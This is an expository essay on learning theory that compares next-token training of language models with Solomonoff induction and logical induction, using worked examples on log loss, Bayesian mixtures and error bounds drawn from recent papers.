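# Next-Token Prediction: Approximate Solomonoff Induction or Approximate Logical Induction?

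## Next-token prediction and two kinds of uncertainty

Developers train large language models on next-token prediction, the task of assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. After "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that come next in the text get higher probabilities.

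This procedure does not use truth or proof. Yet a network trained on mathematical writing will give some probability to "prime" after the words "1,003 is", and it is not obvious what kind of probability that is. Theorists can compare the network with two idealised reasoners. One, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, predicts data from an unknown computable source. The other, the logical inductor, introduced in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

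### Log loss in bits

Training scores each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave it a probability of 0.

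Take the sentence "7 × 8 = 56", split into five tokens, and suppose that a half-trained network gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the text before it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| × | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| = | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 56 | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 12 bits. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1/4,096 for the whole sentence, and minus the base-2 logarithm of that is also 12, because logarithms turn products into sums. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the same factorisation in general form. Pre-training commonly minimises the expected value of this total over the training text.

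The 12 bits have different origins. A network that could multiply would save nearly all of the 2 bits on "56", but nothing on "7" and "8", because being able to multiply doesn't help predict which numbers a writer will pick. Earlier text might help, since the next factors are easy to guess if the lines above read "7 × 6 = 42" and "7 × 7 = 49".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads three times in four. She picks one at random, without checking which, and tosses it eight times, getting six heads. The fair coin produces any particular run of eight tosses with probability 1/256. The biased coin produces this run with probability (3/4)⁶ × (1/4)², or about 1/90. Since she was equally likely to pick either coin, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new data, gives a 74% probability that she has the biased coin, and so about a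 68.5% probability of heads on the next toss. She can improve this estimate by tossing the coin more times, but not by thinking harder.

This is empirical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which source or state of the world produced the data. A source is any process that generates sequences.

Now suppose she wonders whether 1,003 is prime, and has not yet found that 17 × 59 = 1,003. For a large untested number N, Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests estimating the probability that N is prime as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, which follows from the prime number theorem. For 1,003 this is about 14%. She notices that the number is odd, which doubles her estimate to 29%. She tries 3, which does not divide it (43%), then 5 (54%), 7 (63%), 11 (70%) and 13 (75%). Then she finds that 17 divides it, and her estimate falls to zero. The increases before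 that come from a rough argument in which each failed division rules out the share of numbers divisible by that divisor.

Her probability had risen fivefold and then collapsed, though she had observed nothing new about the world. She had not reasoned badly when it was at 75%. Her uncertainty was logical, which means she lacked the computation to work out what followed from what she already knew. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty in nearly the same way, as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

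A person can have both kinds of uncertainty about the same device at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, which only observation can resolve. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, which an onlooker who has not yet worked it out could determine by reasoning alone.

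Log loss does not separate bits lost to empirical uncertainty from bits lost to limited computation, and the two amounts can differ greatly. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses (cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist). Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. A predictor with unlimited computation that knew the program but not the seed could consider every seed and lose at most 128 bits on the whole string. An efficient predictor would lose close to a million. Up to 128 of those bits come from not knowing the seed, which is empirical uncertainty, and the rest come from limited computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds that the classical measures of information, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov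 complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a string), assume observers with unlimited computing power.

### Why ordinary probability theory leaves out logical uncertainty

Bayes' theorem can handle uncertainty about the coins but not about whether 1,003 is composite, because probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic imply that 1,003 is composite, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain that 1,003 is composite, even before trying any divisors. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example using π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this as that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

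A probability distribution spreads weight over the ways things could be. For a mathematical theory, these are its models, the structures in which all its axioms hold, and a sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, that every coherent assignment of probabilities has this form, where "coherent" means that the probabilities of logically related sentences obey the laws of probability. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only about what the axioms leave open. Since 17 × 59 equals 1,003 in every model of arithmetic, 1,003 is prime in none of them, so its probability of being prime must be 0, not 75%.

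The standard defence of the laws of probability makes it awkward to treat the law as an idealisation that a sensible person can break a little. The defence is that anyone whose probabilities break the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. At 75%, our mathematician will pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 1,003 is prime. A bookmaker who has already found that 17 divides 1,003 can sell her the ticket and keep the money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in noting that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer does not. To be safe from every such bet, the mathematician would have to know all the consequences of her beliefs.

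Earlier writers proposed suspending the law until someone proves the implication. Under that proposal she may assign 75%, but she has no reason to prefer it to 5%. A theory of logical uncertainty must provide a way to judge which probabilities are good before anyone has a proof.

### The two readings

On the Solomonoff reading, next-token training approximates a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of many possible sources, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the text so far. In the limit, training approximates the Solomonoff predictor, whose mixture includes every computable source and favours short programs. The probability of "prime" after "1,003 is" is then a forecast of what the source of this text will write.

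On the logical-induction reading, next-token training on mathematical text approximates the credences of a logical inductor. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities such that, if they are treated as prices, no efficient trader can exploit them for unlimited profit at limited risk. The probability of "prime" then reflects how likely 1,003 is to be prime, given the calculation done so far.

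Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved a version of the Solomonoff reading. Zenil and colleagues deny that likelihood training alone approximates Solomonoff induction. In their view, it fits whatever conditional probabilities the training data supply, with no weighting by program length. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues described an ideal algorithm, which they call impractical, and made no claim about neural networks. Anyone who wants to extend their theory to language models has to argue that it applies to them.

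### What does the approximating

"Next-token training approximates" is loose wording, since at least three different things could be the approximator.

The most common candidate is the trained network as it reads a context. Its parameters are fixed, but its predictions change because each one depends on all the text so far. After six heads in eight tosses, for example, its probability for heads may rise. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, treat this as learning at two levels: training changes the parameters across many tasks, and the finished network then adapts to a single task through its context alone. They start from the result that if the network is expressive enough and training reaches the lowest possible log loss, its predictions match those of the Bayesian mixture over the sources in its training data. They then ask how much of this result holds in practice,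 where training always falls short of that minimum.

A second candidate is the training run as it passes through the corpus. After each batch of text, gradient descent changes the parameters a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss, so the run is a learner that predicts, gets a score and revises. The dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests, with admitted hand-waving, that this process of fitting a big enough function by local optimisation amounts to a low-compute version of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei make a separate claim for each candidate: that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

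There is some reason to treat pretraining and in-context learning separately. The LessWrong post *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff* points out that pretraining is a fairly simple algorithm that needs a great deal of data, whereas in-context learning needs much less data and draws on a huge number of learned parameters. The post tests only in-context learning, on small models, and its author remains unsure whether these models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to score well.

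In the final case, the network writes out reasoning steps. Its parameters are again fixed, but its own output becomes part of its context. This matters a lot for 1,003, because a standard language model does a limited amount of computation before each token, and an answer given straight after the question has to come from that limited computation. A network that first writes "1,003 ÷ 7 leaves 2" and continues can work through the divisors as the mathematician did, and its probability for "prime" can change as hers did.

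The verdict may therefore differ from one approximator to another, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives direct evidence that it can. It compares language models' probabilities with exact Bayesian results in two settings, 20Q and ProteinWorld. Without written reasoning, models of every family and release year updated inaccurately. On ProteinWorld, the modern ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. On 20Q, reasoning improved every model substantially, and modern reasoning models came close to the exact answer. The uncertainty in these tasks is empirical, as in the coin example, but the correct answer still has to be calculated (it was 74% for the coins). A model that skips the calculation can get the update wrong, which is a logical shortfall even though the problem is empirical.

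### Why mathematical text is the test case

When predicting a report of yesterday's weather, a predictor can be empirically uncertain about both the weather and what the writer will say, so it is hard to tell which of the two its probabilities reflect. They are easier to separate in mathematics, where, with some exceptions, true statements follow from the usual axioms. Enough computation therefore removes all doubt about a fact such as whether 1,003 is prime. The text remains uncertain because the people who write it make mistakes and choose what to mention.

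If one writer in twenty mistakenly calls 1,003 prime, a predictor that knows its factors still minimises its log loss by giving "prime" 5%. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which two equally common authors contradict each other and write in recognisably different styles. One always says that 1,003 is prime, the other always says that it is composite, and the style of a passage identifies its author four times in five. The best next-token predictor then puts the probability that 1,003 is prime at 80% in one style and 20% in the other. With these probabilities as prices for a contract that pays $1 if 1,003 is prime, a trader could buy at 20 cents, sell at 80 and make 60 cents whether or not it is prime.

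Dragonevskiy grants that the predictor has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. But he argues that a person who asks the model a question chooses the style freely, and that this choice carries no information about 1,003. The gap follows from Bayes' rule, so more data or a larger network would not close it. Its size in a real corpus, where most authors agree about most arithmetic, has to be measured.

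What authors choose to write about biases the written record, even when everything they write is true. Hardly anyone writes that 1,002 is composite, because it is obviously even. An author writing an exercise is more likely to pick 1,003, which looks prime but is composite. A network trained on such exercises could come to expect "composite" after prime-looking numbers more often than such numbers are actually composite, and this would lower its log loss on new exercises of the same kind.

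## Theory: why minimising log loss leads towards a Bayesian mixture over sources

The Solomonoff reading is based on an easily proved theorem that the Bayesian mixture over the training sources has the lowest expected log loss. It is harder to argue from this theorem that training leads to the Solomonoff predictor, because real training doesn't reach that minimum and nobody has shown that the sources behind human text include every computable one.

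### The Solomonoff predictor

Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, reading a program made of coin tosses. Usually it prints nothing or gets stuck in a loop, but now and then the tosses happen to spell out a program that prints a pattern. The Solomonoff predictor gives a string x the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Any particular program turns up with probability 1/2 for each of its bits, so

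M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to this sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth. A program's length counts only the bits that the computer has read by the time it has printed x, so that the same run isn't counted twice. Dividing M(x followed by 0) by M(x) gives the probability that the next bit is 0. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* that this is Bayesian inference over programs. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length) and drops out as soon as its output disagrees with the data.

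The sum also covers random sources, because a program can use the coin tosses that follow it on the input as random bits. M is therefore a mixture over all computable sources, in which a source μ has a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. No algorithm can compute M exactly, but one can approach it from below by running more programs for longer.

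A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) restates it as a limit on log loss, in which M's total loss on any string exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, M loses at most 1,000 bits more than a predictor that had the right source from the start, however long the string is.

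Solomonoff also found a limit on the error in the probabilities themselves. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between M's probability and the true source's. The expected total error over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2, which is about 693 for the 1,000-bit source. Because this total is finite, the error must shrink towards zero, so M's predictions converge on those of the source. The limit applies to the average over sequences that the source might produce, so a single unlucky sequence can exceed it.

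Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching to another computer changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every source, but that number may be large. Young notes that a sufficiently bad choice makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

### A mixture of two sources

The same arithmetic works for a mixture small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the source prints 0101… forever with probability 1/32, and tosses a fair coin for each bit with probability 31/32. A five-bit program would have a weight of 1/32 in M.

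Suppose the ten bits 0101010101 arrive. The alternating source gives this string a probability of 1 and the coin gives it 1/1,024. The mixture therefore gives it 1/32 + (31/32 × 1/1,024), which is 1,055/32,768. The alternating source's posterior probability is its share of that total, 1,024/1,055, or about 0.971. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.971 plus half of the remaining 0.029, or about 0.985.

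| Matching bits so far | Posterior of the alternating source | Probability of the correct next bit | Mixture's total loss | Coin's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.516 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 0.508 | 0.754 | 4.02 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 4.96 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | 0.99997 | 0.99999 | 5.00 bits | 20 bits |

However long the pattern continues, the mixture's total loss never exceeds 5 bits, because 5 is the base-2 logarithm of 32. Its squared errors over the infinite sequence sum to about 2.04, below the bound of 5 × ln 2, or 3.47. If the coin were the true source, the mixture would lose at most 0.046 bits more than the coin. With a smaller prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ instead of 1/32, the mixture would learn more slowly. The alternating source would outweigh the coin only after about twenty matching bits, and the bound on the total loss would be 20 bits.

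### Why training favours the mixture

Grau-Moya and colleagues credit the theorem about training to Ortega and colleagues (2019). Each training step draws a source from a prior, generates a sequence from that source, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on the sequence. The network never receives the prior or the name of the source.

Counting shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. Suppose the two sources above generate 32,768 training sequences, of which about 1,024 alternate and the other 31,744 are coin tosses. About 31 of the coin-toss sequences begin with 0101010101 by chance, so about 1,055 sequences begin that way. The next bit is 0 in the 1,024 alternating sequences and in about half of the 31 others, which is about 1,039.5 of the 1,055. A predictor therefore minimises its log loss after these ten bits by giving 0 a probability of about 0.985, the same probability that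 Bayes' theorem gave.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give the general argument. Let ξ(x) be the probability of the sequence x when the choice of source is itself uncertain, that is, the sum over sources of each source's prior weight times the probability that it gives to x. Then for any predictor ρ,

expected log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

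H(ξ) is the entropy of the training data, and no predictor can have a lower expected loss. D(ξ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL gap, which is the average extra loss in bits that ρ incurs because its probabilities differ from those of ξ. The gap is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ (Gibbs' inequality). The mixture ξ is therefore the only predictor with the lowest expected loss, and a network that reached this minimum would update its predictions within a context exactly as a Bayesian would.

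The theorem concerns only the network's outputs. It does not imply that the network stores a list of sources or computes a posterior probability for each. Genewein and colleagues call the trained network an amortised Bayesian predictor, meaning that training does the heavy computation for inference in advance and the network then approximates the result in one pass.

The theorem is also weaker than the word "Bayesian" suggests, because ξ is just the distribution of the training data, and minimising log loss leads to that distribution whatever it is. The same distribution can usually be described as a mixture in many ways. The data in the example could come from two sources, or from a single source that starts by choosing at random whether to alternate or toss coins, and the best predictor would be the same. The Bayesian description is useful because the data contain many recurring processes,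 each of which a reader can recognise from a short stretch of its output.

### Training towards the universal mixture

This theorem yields the Solomonoff predictor only if the training data come from every computable source, with the right weights. To produce such data, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe training a model on the output of a universal computer that is fed random bits. This output has the distribution M by definition, so M is also the predictor with the lowest loss.

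Nobody can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs, some of them never stop, and some outputs never end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limit each program to L bits, s steps and n symbols of output. Their computable version of M adds up 2^(−length) only over programs within these limits, and it rises to M as all three limits grow. Each limit excludes some sources, and the step limit excludes even a very short program if it needs more than s steps to print its first symbol. This matters for mathematics, where a simple question can take a long time to answer.

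Most random programs print little of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that sampling programs from almost any other computable distribution still gives a universal mixture, as long as every finite program has a positive probability and no single infinite input does. In their case, favouring more promising programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They trained several kinds of network on such data, and the results are relevant to how far training can get in practice.

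To conclude that a network converges to M, we must assume that it can represent the mixture, that the training algorithm finds the parameters that do so, and that there is unlimited data. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the first two assumptions "unrealistic", and add that the conclusion follows tautologically once they are granted.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. On a finite training set, the predictor with the lowest loss is a table of how often each training sequence occurred, which gives every other sequence a probability of zero. With 32,768 sequences of ten bits, this table is close to the true distribution, because there are only 1,024 possible strings. With 32,768 sequences of 256 coin tosses, practically every sequence is unique, so the table is a list of memorised strings. A real network does better than this on new text. The theorem does not explain why, so the reason must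 lie in the architecture and training procedure, whose effects Grau-Moya and colleagues leave to experiment.

### When training stops short of the minimum

Li and Teng drop the assumption of perfect training. They ask how much of the Bayesian guarantee still holds if the KL gap is η, meaning that the network's expected log loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum.

If test sources are drawn with the same prior weights as in training, the network's total squared error, averaged over sources, exceeds the mixture's by at most η × ln 2, where η is the gap in bits between their log losses. For a gap of 0.001 bits, that is about 0.0007. The proof uses the fact that the network's average error exactly equals the mixture's average error plus the squared difference between the two predictors, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture.

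For one particular source with prior weight w, the guarantee is much weaker. Li and Teng show that the total squared error is at most about

1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a source with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and again a gap of 0.001 bits, the logarithmic term is 20 and the approximation term is 0.001 × 2²⁰, or about 1,049. The exact mixture has only the logarithmic term, so the upper bound on its squared error is about 14. With the approximation term, the bound rises to about 1,170.

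The reason is that rare sources have little effect on the average loss that training minimises. This source supplies only one training sequence in a million, so a network could lose a thousand extra bits on every sequence from it and raise its average loss per sequence by only a thousandth of a bit.

Li and Teng also prove that no better guarantee is possible, apart from constant factors, by constructing a predictor that fails in this way. Their construction starts with a source that always prints one fixed sequence. Suppose hardly any other source begins the same way, so the mixture gives the opening stretch of this sequence a probability of about 2⁻²⁰. The bad predictor copies the mixture except after that opening, where it gives each of the next 1,048 bits of the sequence a probability of 1/2. Each altered prediction adds at most 2⁻²⁰ bits to the average loss, so together they add less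 than 0.001 bits. On the source itself, the predictor does no better than chance for 1,048 bits in a row, and its total squared error is at least 524. In the universal mixture, infinitely many sources allow such a failure, with an error of order η × 2^(K(μ)). An approximation's error can therefore grow exponentially with the source's complexity, while the exact Solomonoff predictor's error grows at most in proportion to it.

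This is a worst case over all predictors with a given gap, and Li and Teng do not claim that gradient descent finds the bad ones. A real network uses the same parameters for many sources, so training on common sources may help it predict rare ones. Li and Teng suggest that the contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but badly on some rare tasks. Other explanations also fit this pattern, including a lack of relevant training data.

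A gap of 0.001 bits is also very optimistic, because η is the total over the whole sequence. A shortfall of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, which makes the approximation term 1,000 even for a source that supplies 1% of the training data.

More training data of the right kind can repair some of this. Li and Teng prove that if no source is more than C times as common in the test as it was in training, the average excess error is of order log₂ C + Cη. For a family of related sources, the guarantee depends on the family's total share of the training data. If developers raise a neglected family to 1% of the data, C is 100, and with a gap η of 0.001 bits the two terms are about 6.6 and 0.1. Li and Teng offer this as a rationale for targeted sampling and synthetic data. They also show that if developers measure the loss separately for each category of task and keep every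 gap small, the bound no longer divides by the category's share.

By the same theorem, the choice of universal computer matters more than in the classical theory. If two computers assign complexities that differ by up to c bits, then C can be as large as 4^c. A ten-bit difference would add about ten bits to the exact predictor's total log loss, but it can multiply the effect of an approximation error by about a million.

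Li and Teng extend the average-case guarantee to finite training sets by adding an error term that falls exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 100-bit string can occur, that square is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, so no feasible amount of data would make the bound informative. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs in their preprint, and say they then checked and revised them.

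### From human text to a universal mixture

Language models train mostly on what people have written, not on the output of random programs. By the theorem, minimising log loss therefore leads them towards a mixture over the sources of human text, weighted by how common each source is in the corpus. The Solomonoff reading requires this mixture to be universal, or close to it.

Genewein and colleagues argue that minimising log loss over a huge and varied collection of code, mathematics and literature amounts to training on a distribution that is "highly biased but approximately universal". They rely on the result that you can sample programs from a biased distribution without losing universality, and they treat human text as a bias towards interesting programs.

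That result applies to programs run on a universal computer, where every program has some chance of being picked. Nobody has shown that human text has this form, and variety alone would not be enough. The loss of a universal mixture must stay within a fixed number of bits of the loss of every computable source, however long the sequence. A fair coin can produce every finite string, but it does not meet this requirement. Young compares it with a source that prints only zeros. After n zeros, the coin has lost n bits and the other source none, so the difference grows without limit. No trained network can meet the requirement either, because a program could run the network and always print the bit to which it gives the lower probability.

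Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They write that human data do not cover the outputs of all programs, that transformers with a fixed context length are not universal, and that a gap will always remain. They add that if a source has no weight in the training distribution, no prompt can make the ideal Bayesian predictor give it any weight.

Their account of the remaining gap is too optimistic in one respect. They split a network's loss on a source into the entropy of the source, the Solomonoff predictor's excess over that entropy, and the gap between the Solomonoff predictor and the network. They average this last gap over sequences from the Solomonoff mixture, but the loss on a particular source depends on the average over sequences from that source. Li and Teng's construction shows that the two averages can differ by a factor of about 1/w. A network could therefore approximate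 the mixture very well overall and still be poor at, say, proofs in a rarely used notation.

#### Wan and Mei's proof

Wan and Mei try to connect language models to the Solomonoff predictor without assuming anything about where the text came from. Their argument uses the equivalence between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model to encode a string x in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on x. A program that contains the model, the code for x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for generating a continuation will print x. Wan and Mei add up 2^(−length) over these programs, one for each seed, to get M̄(x). Solomonoff's M(x) is the same sum over all programs that print x, so M̄(x) cannot exceed it. Lower log loss means shorter codes, so training raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

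Any compressor also gives a lower bound on M(x). For example, a zip file together with its decompressor is a program that prints x, and a better zip algorithm would raise the bound. Wan and Mei do not put an upper limit on the gap between the lower bound and M(x), which they would need to do to show that language models approximate M.

They also build the model's parameters into the universal computer, so the parameters add nothing to a program's length. For a 100-gigabyte model, this shortens every program that uses the model by 800 billion bits. The theory allows any universal computer, but with this one, strings that the model already predicts well count as simple by construction.

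Wan and Mei's second theorem tries to extend the claim to next-token prediction by replacing the ratio of two values of M with the ratio of two values of M̄. But M̄ is only a lower bound on M, and lower bounds on two numbers do not determine their ratio. If M gives 0.4 to the text so far and 0.3 to the text with one more token, the token's probability is 0.75. M̄ might give 0.04 and 0.004, which are both below M's values, and the token's probability would then be 0.1. The proof does establish that M̄, after rescaling, makes the same predictions as the network, but this is expected because Wan and Mei constructed M̄ from the network.

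By their estimate, the code also needs two extra bits per token, so M̄(x) falls behind the network's own probability for x by a factor of four with each token. M stays within a fixed factor of the network's probability because the network is itself a computable source. M̄ therefore shrinks as a fraction of M as the text gets longer. Arithmetic coding would fix this, since it needs only a fixed overhead for a whole sequence, but there would still be no limit on the gap.

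Wan and Mei support their theory with an experiment on few-shot prompting, in which a prompt includes a few solved examples. They reason that a model should learn more from examples on which it has low confidence. They tested this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three text-classification tasks. Low-confidence examples led to higher accuracy than high-confidence ones in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. But many theories of learning would also favour low-confidence examples, so the result gives little reason to prefer Solomonoff's. Zenil and colleagues object more generally that low log loss cannot show that a model weights programs by 2^(−length).

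#### A mixture over simpler machines

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) present the idea as a hypothesis and list evidence for and against it. One piece of evidence in favour is that theorists have found ways to make neural networks, including transformers, emulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Young and Witbrock also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that would perform well if trained alone. They compare training to induction over programs, with useful subnetworks gaining weight as the data come in.

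The evidence against this comes from the limits of real networks. Emulating every Turing machine takes unlimited memory, which the usual constructions get by using numbers with unlimited precision. Real networks have neither. Young and Witbrock cite experiments by Delétang and colleagues in which trained transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and worse on tasks that need more.

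They therefore suggest that transformers instead behave like Bayesian mixtures over simpler machines, such as finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Two states are enough to print 0101…, but no finite-state automaton can check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. A mixture over such machines would still be Bayesian and learn from context, but it would dominate only the sources in its class. This weaker claim fits the theory of log loss as well as the Solomonoff reading does, and it doesn't require human text to be universal.

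#### Datasets and weights

Another mismatch is that the Solomonoff predictor works on one sequence, whereas a language model trains on many separate documents. Young points out that if the documents were joined into a single string, their order would carry information that the documents themselves do not. If they were sorted, for example, the predictor would learn the sorting. It might also settle on a program more complicated than the one that generated the documents.

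Young's alternative, hierarchical Solomonoff induction, starts with a prior over universal computers, each of which has its own version of M. After each document, the method multiplies each computer's weight by the probability its version of M gave that document. The order of the documents doesn't affect the final weights because multiplication is commutative. The construction follows de Finetti's theorem, which states that data whose order is irrelevant can be described as independent draws from a single unknown source. Young assumes that a computable form of this theorem holds for strings.

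Young proves that the hierarchical version is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on a single sequence. On a dataset, its total excess error is at most the complexity of the true generator under the prior, so the average excess per document falls to zero as the dataset grows. Hierarchical induction therefore provides a Solomonoff-style ideal for the training run, as opposed to the finished network. This is not evidence that training comes close to that ideal. Hierarchical induction uses every universal computer at once, while gradient descent makes small changes to one network.

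A preference for simplicity might instead come from the network's parameters. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives an upper bound on the error of Bayesian learning on neural networks that also holds for data unlike the training data. But gradient descent ends with a single set of parameters rather than averaging over a posterior.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) starts from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the parameters slightly after each update. It considers looped transformers, which apply the same layers as many times as the computation needs, and whose parameters are all multiples of some fixed number δ. For each function f, the paper looks at the smallest sum of absolute parameter values, in units of δ, among the networks that compute f. As f becomes more complex, the ratio of this sum to K(f)/log₂ K(f) tends to 1, where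 K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The theorem also covers sums of squares and other powers.

The proof compares the number of non-zero parameters with the length of a program. A program that describes a network with N non-zero parameters has to specify their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits per parameter. Conversely, Musat shows how to store almost that much information in the choice of positions. A million non-zero parameters therefore correspond to a program of roughly 20 million bits, and a penalty on large parameters acts as a penalty on long programs.

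This partly answers the objection by Zenil and colleagues that likelihood training does not weight programs by length, because weight decay could supply that weighting. But the link to Solomonoff's prior holds only at the global optimum of the training objective, with the right strength of weight decay and an architecture that can compute any computable function. Standard transformers have a fixed number of layers, and nobody knows whether their training gets near a global optimum.

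Musat's optimum also corresponds to the single most probable function under Solomonoff's prior, whereas the Solomonoff predictor averages over all functions. Based on preliminary work, Musat thinks that a full posterior over parameters, starting from a common prior such as a Gaussian, is unlikely to match the posterior over functions under Solomonoff's prior. Choosing one function and averaging over all of them differ most when there is little evidence. In the two-source example, the alternating source has a posterior of 0.508 after five matching bits. A predictor that used only this more probable source would give the expected next bit a probability of 1, so its loss would be infinite if the other bit came. The mixture gives the expected bit a probability of 0.754, so its loss in that case would be about 2 bits.

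## Theory: whether next-token training supplies what logical induction requires

The Solomonoff reading starts from a theorem about log loss. No comparable theorem links log loss to logical induction, so the case for the logical-induction reading depends on how closely the parts of next-token training match those of logical induction.

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, traders buy and sell notes that pay $1 if a sentence is true. Each day a slow deductive process, such as a theorem prover, proves more sentences. A trader is efficient if its strategy runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

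Suppose a market sells contracts that pay $1 if N is prime, and prices them at 30 cents for every large N ending in 5. A trader can sell one contract, wait for the theorem prover to show that N is composite, keep the 30 cents, and then sell the next. The trader never risks more than 70 cents, yet its profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Nobody seems to have argued in full that pretraining produces anything of this kind. In a thesis, Pozorski (2021) adds prediction markets to neural networks and calls the resulting models logical inductors over the distribution they learn. But the markets are an extra component, and the thesis tests the models on simple binary classification. People have remarked in online discussions that penalizing running time makes Solomonoff induction a bit more like logical induction, but that compares two ideals and doesn't involve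 neural networks. Dragonevskiy's no-arbitrage test does concern language models, and the best next-token predictor fails it.

### Sentences

A logical inductor assigns one probability to each sentence of a formal language. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and an experimenter has to choose how to convert these into a credence. Suppose that after "1,003 is" a model gives 6% to "prime", 2% to "composite" and 4% to "not prime". Comparing "prime" with "composite" gives a credence of 6/8, or 75%, that 1,003 is prime. Counting "not prime" as well gives 6/12, or 50%. The experimenter could also ask "Is 1,003 prime?" and use the probability of "Yes", which might give yet another figure.

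A perfectly trained model would have this problem too. Its probability for "Yes" would be the share of such questions answered "Yes" in the training text, and people who write quiz questions choose different numbers from people who write plain statements.

A logical inductor can also price two equivalent sentences differently for a while, but a trader can then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. A trader that can efficiently recognise a whole family of such pairs will keep profiting until the price gaps close. Pretraining has no counterpart to this trade, because log loss scores each wording only on the text in which it occurs.

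### The deductive process

A deductive process adds only proved sentences, never withdraws one, and eventually includes every sentence that follows from the axioms. A training corpus does not have all of these properties, though some of the gaps matter more than others.

The order of the training data matters least. Developers shuffle their documents, so a network may be trained on a corollary long before the theorem, but the theory allows sentences to arrive in any computable order, provided that they all arrive eventually.

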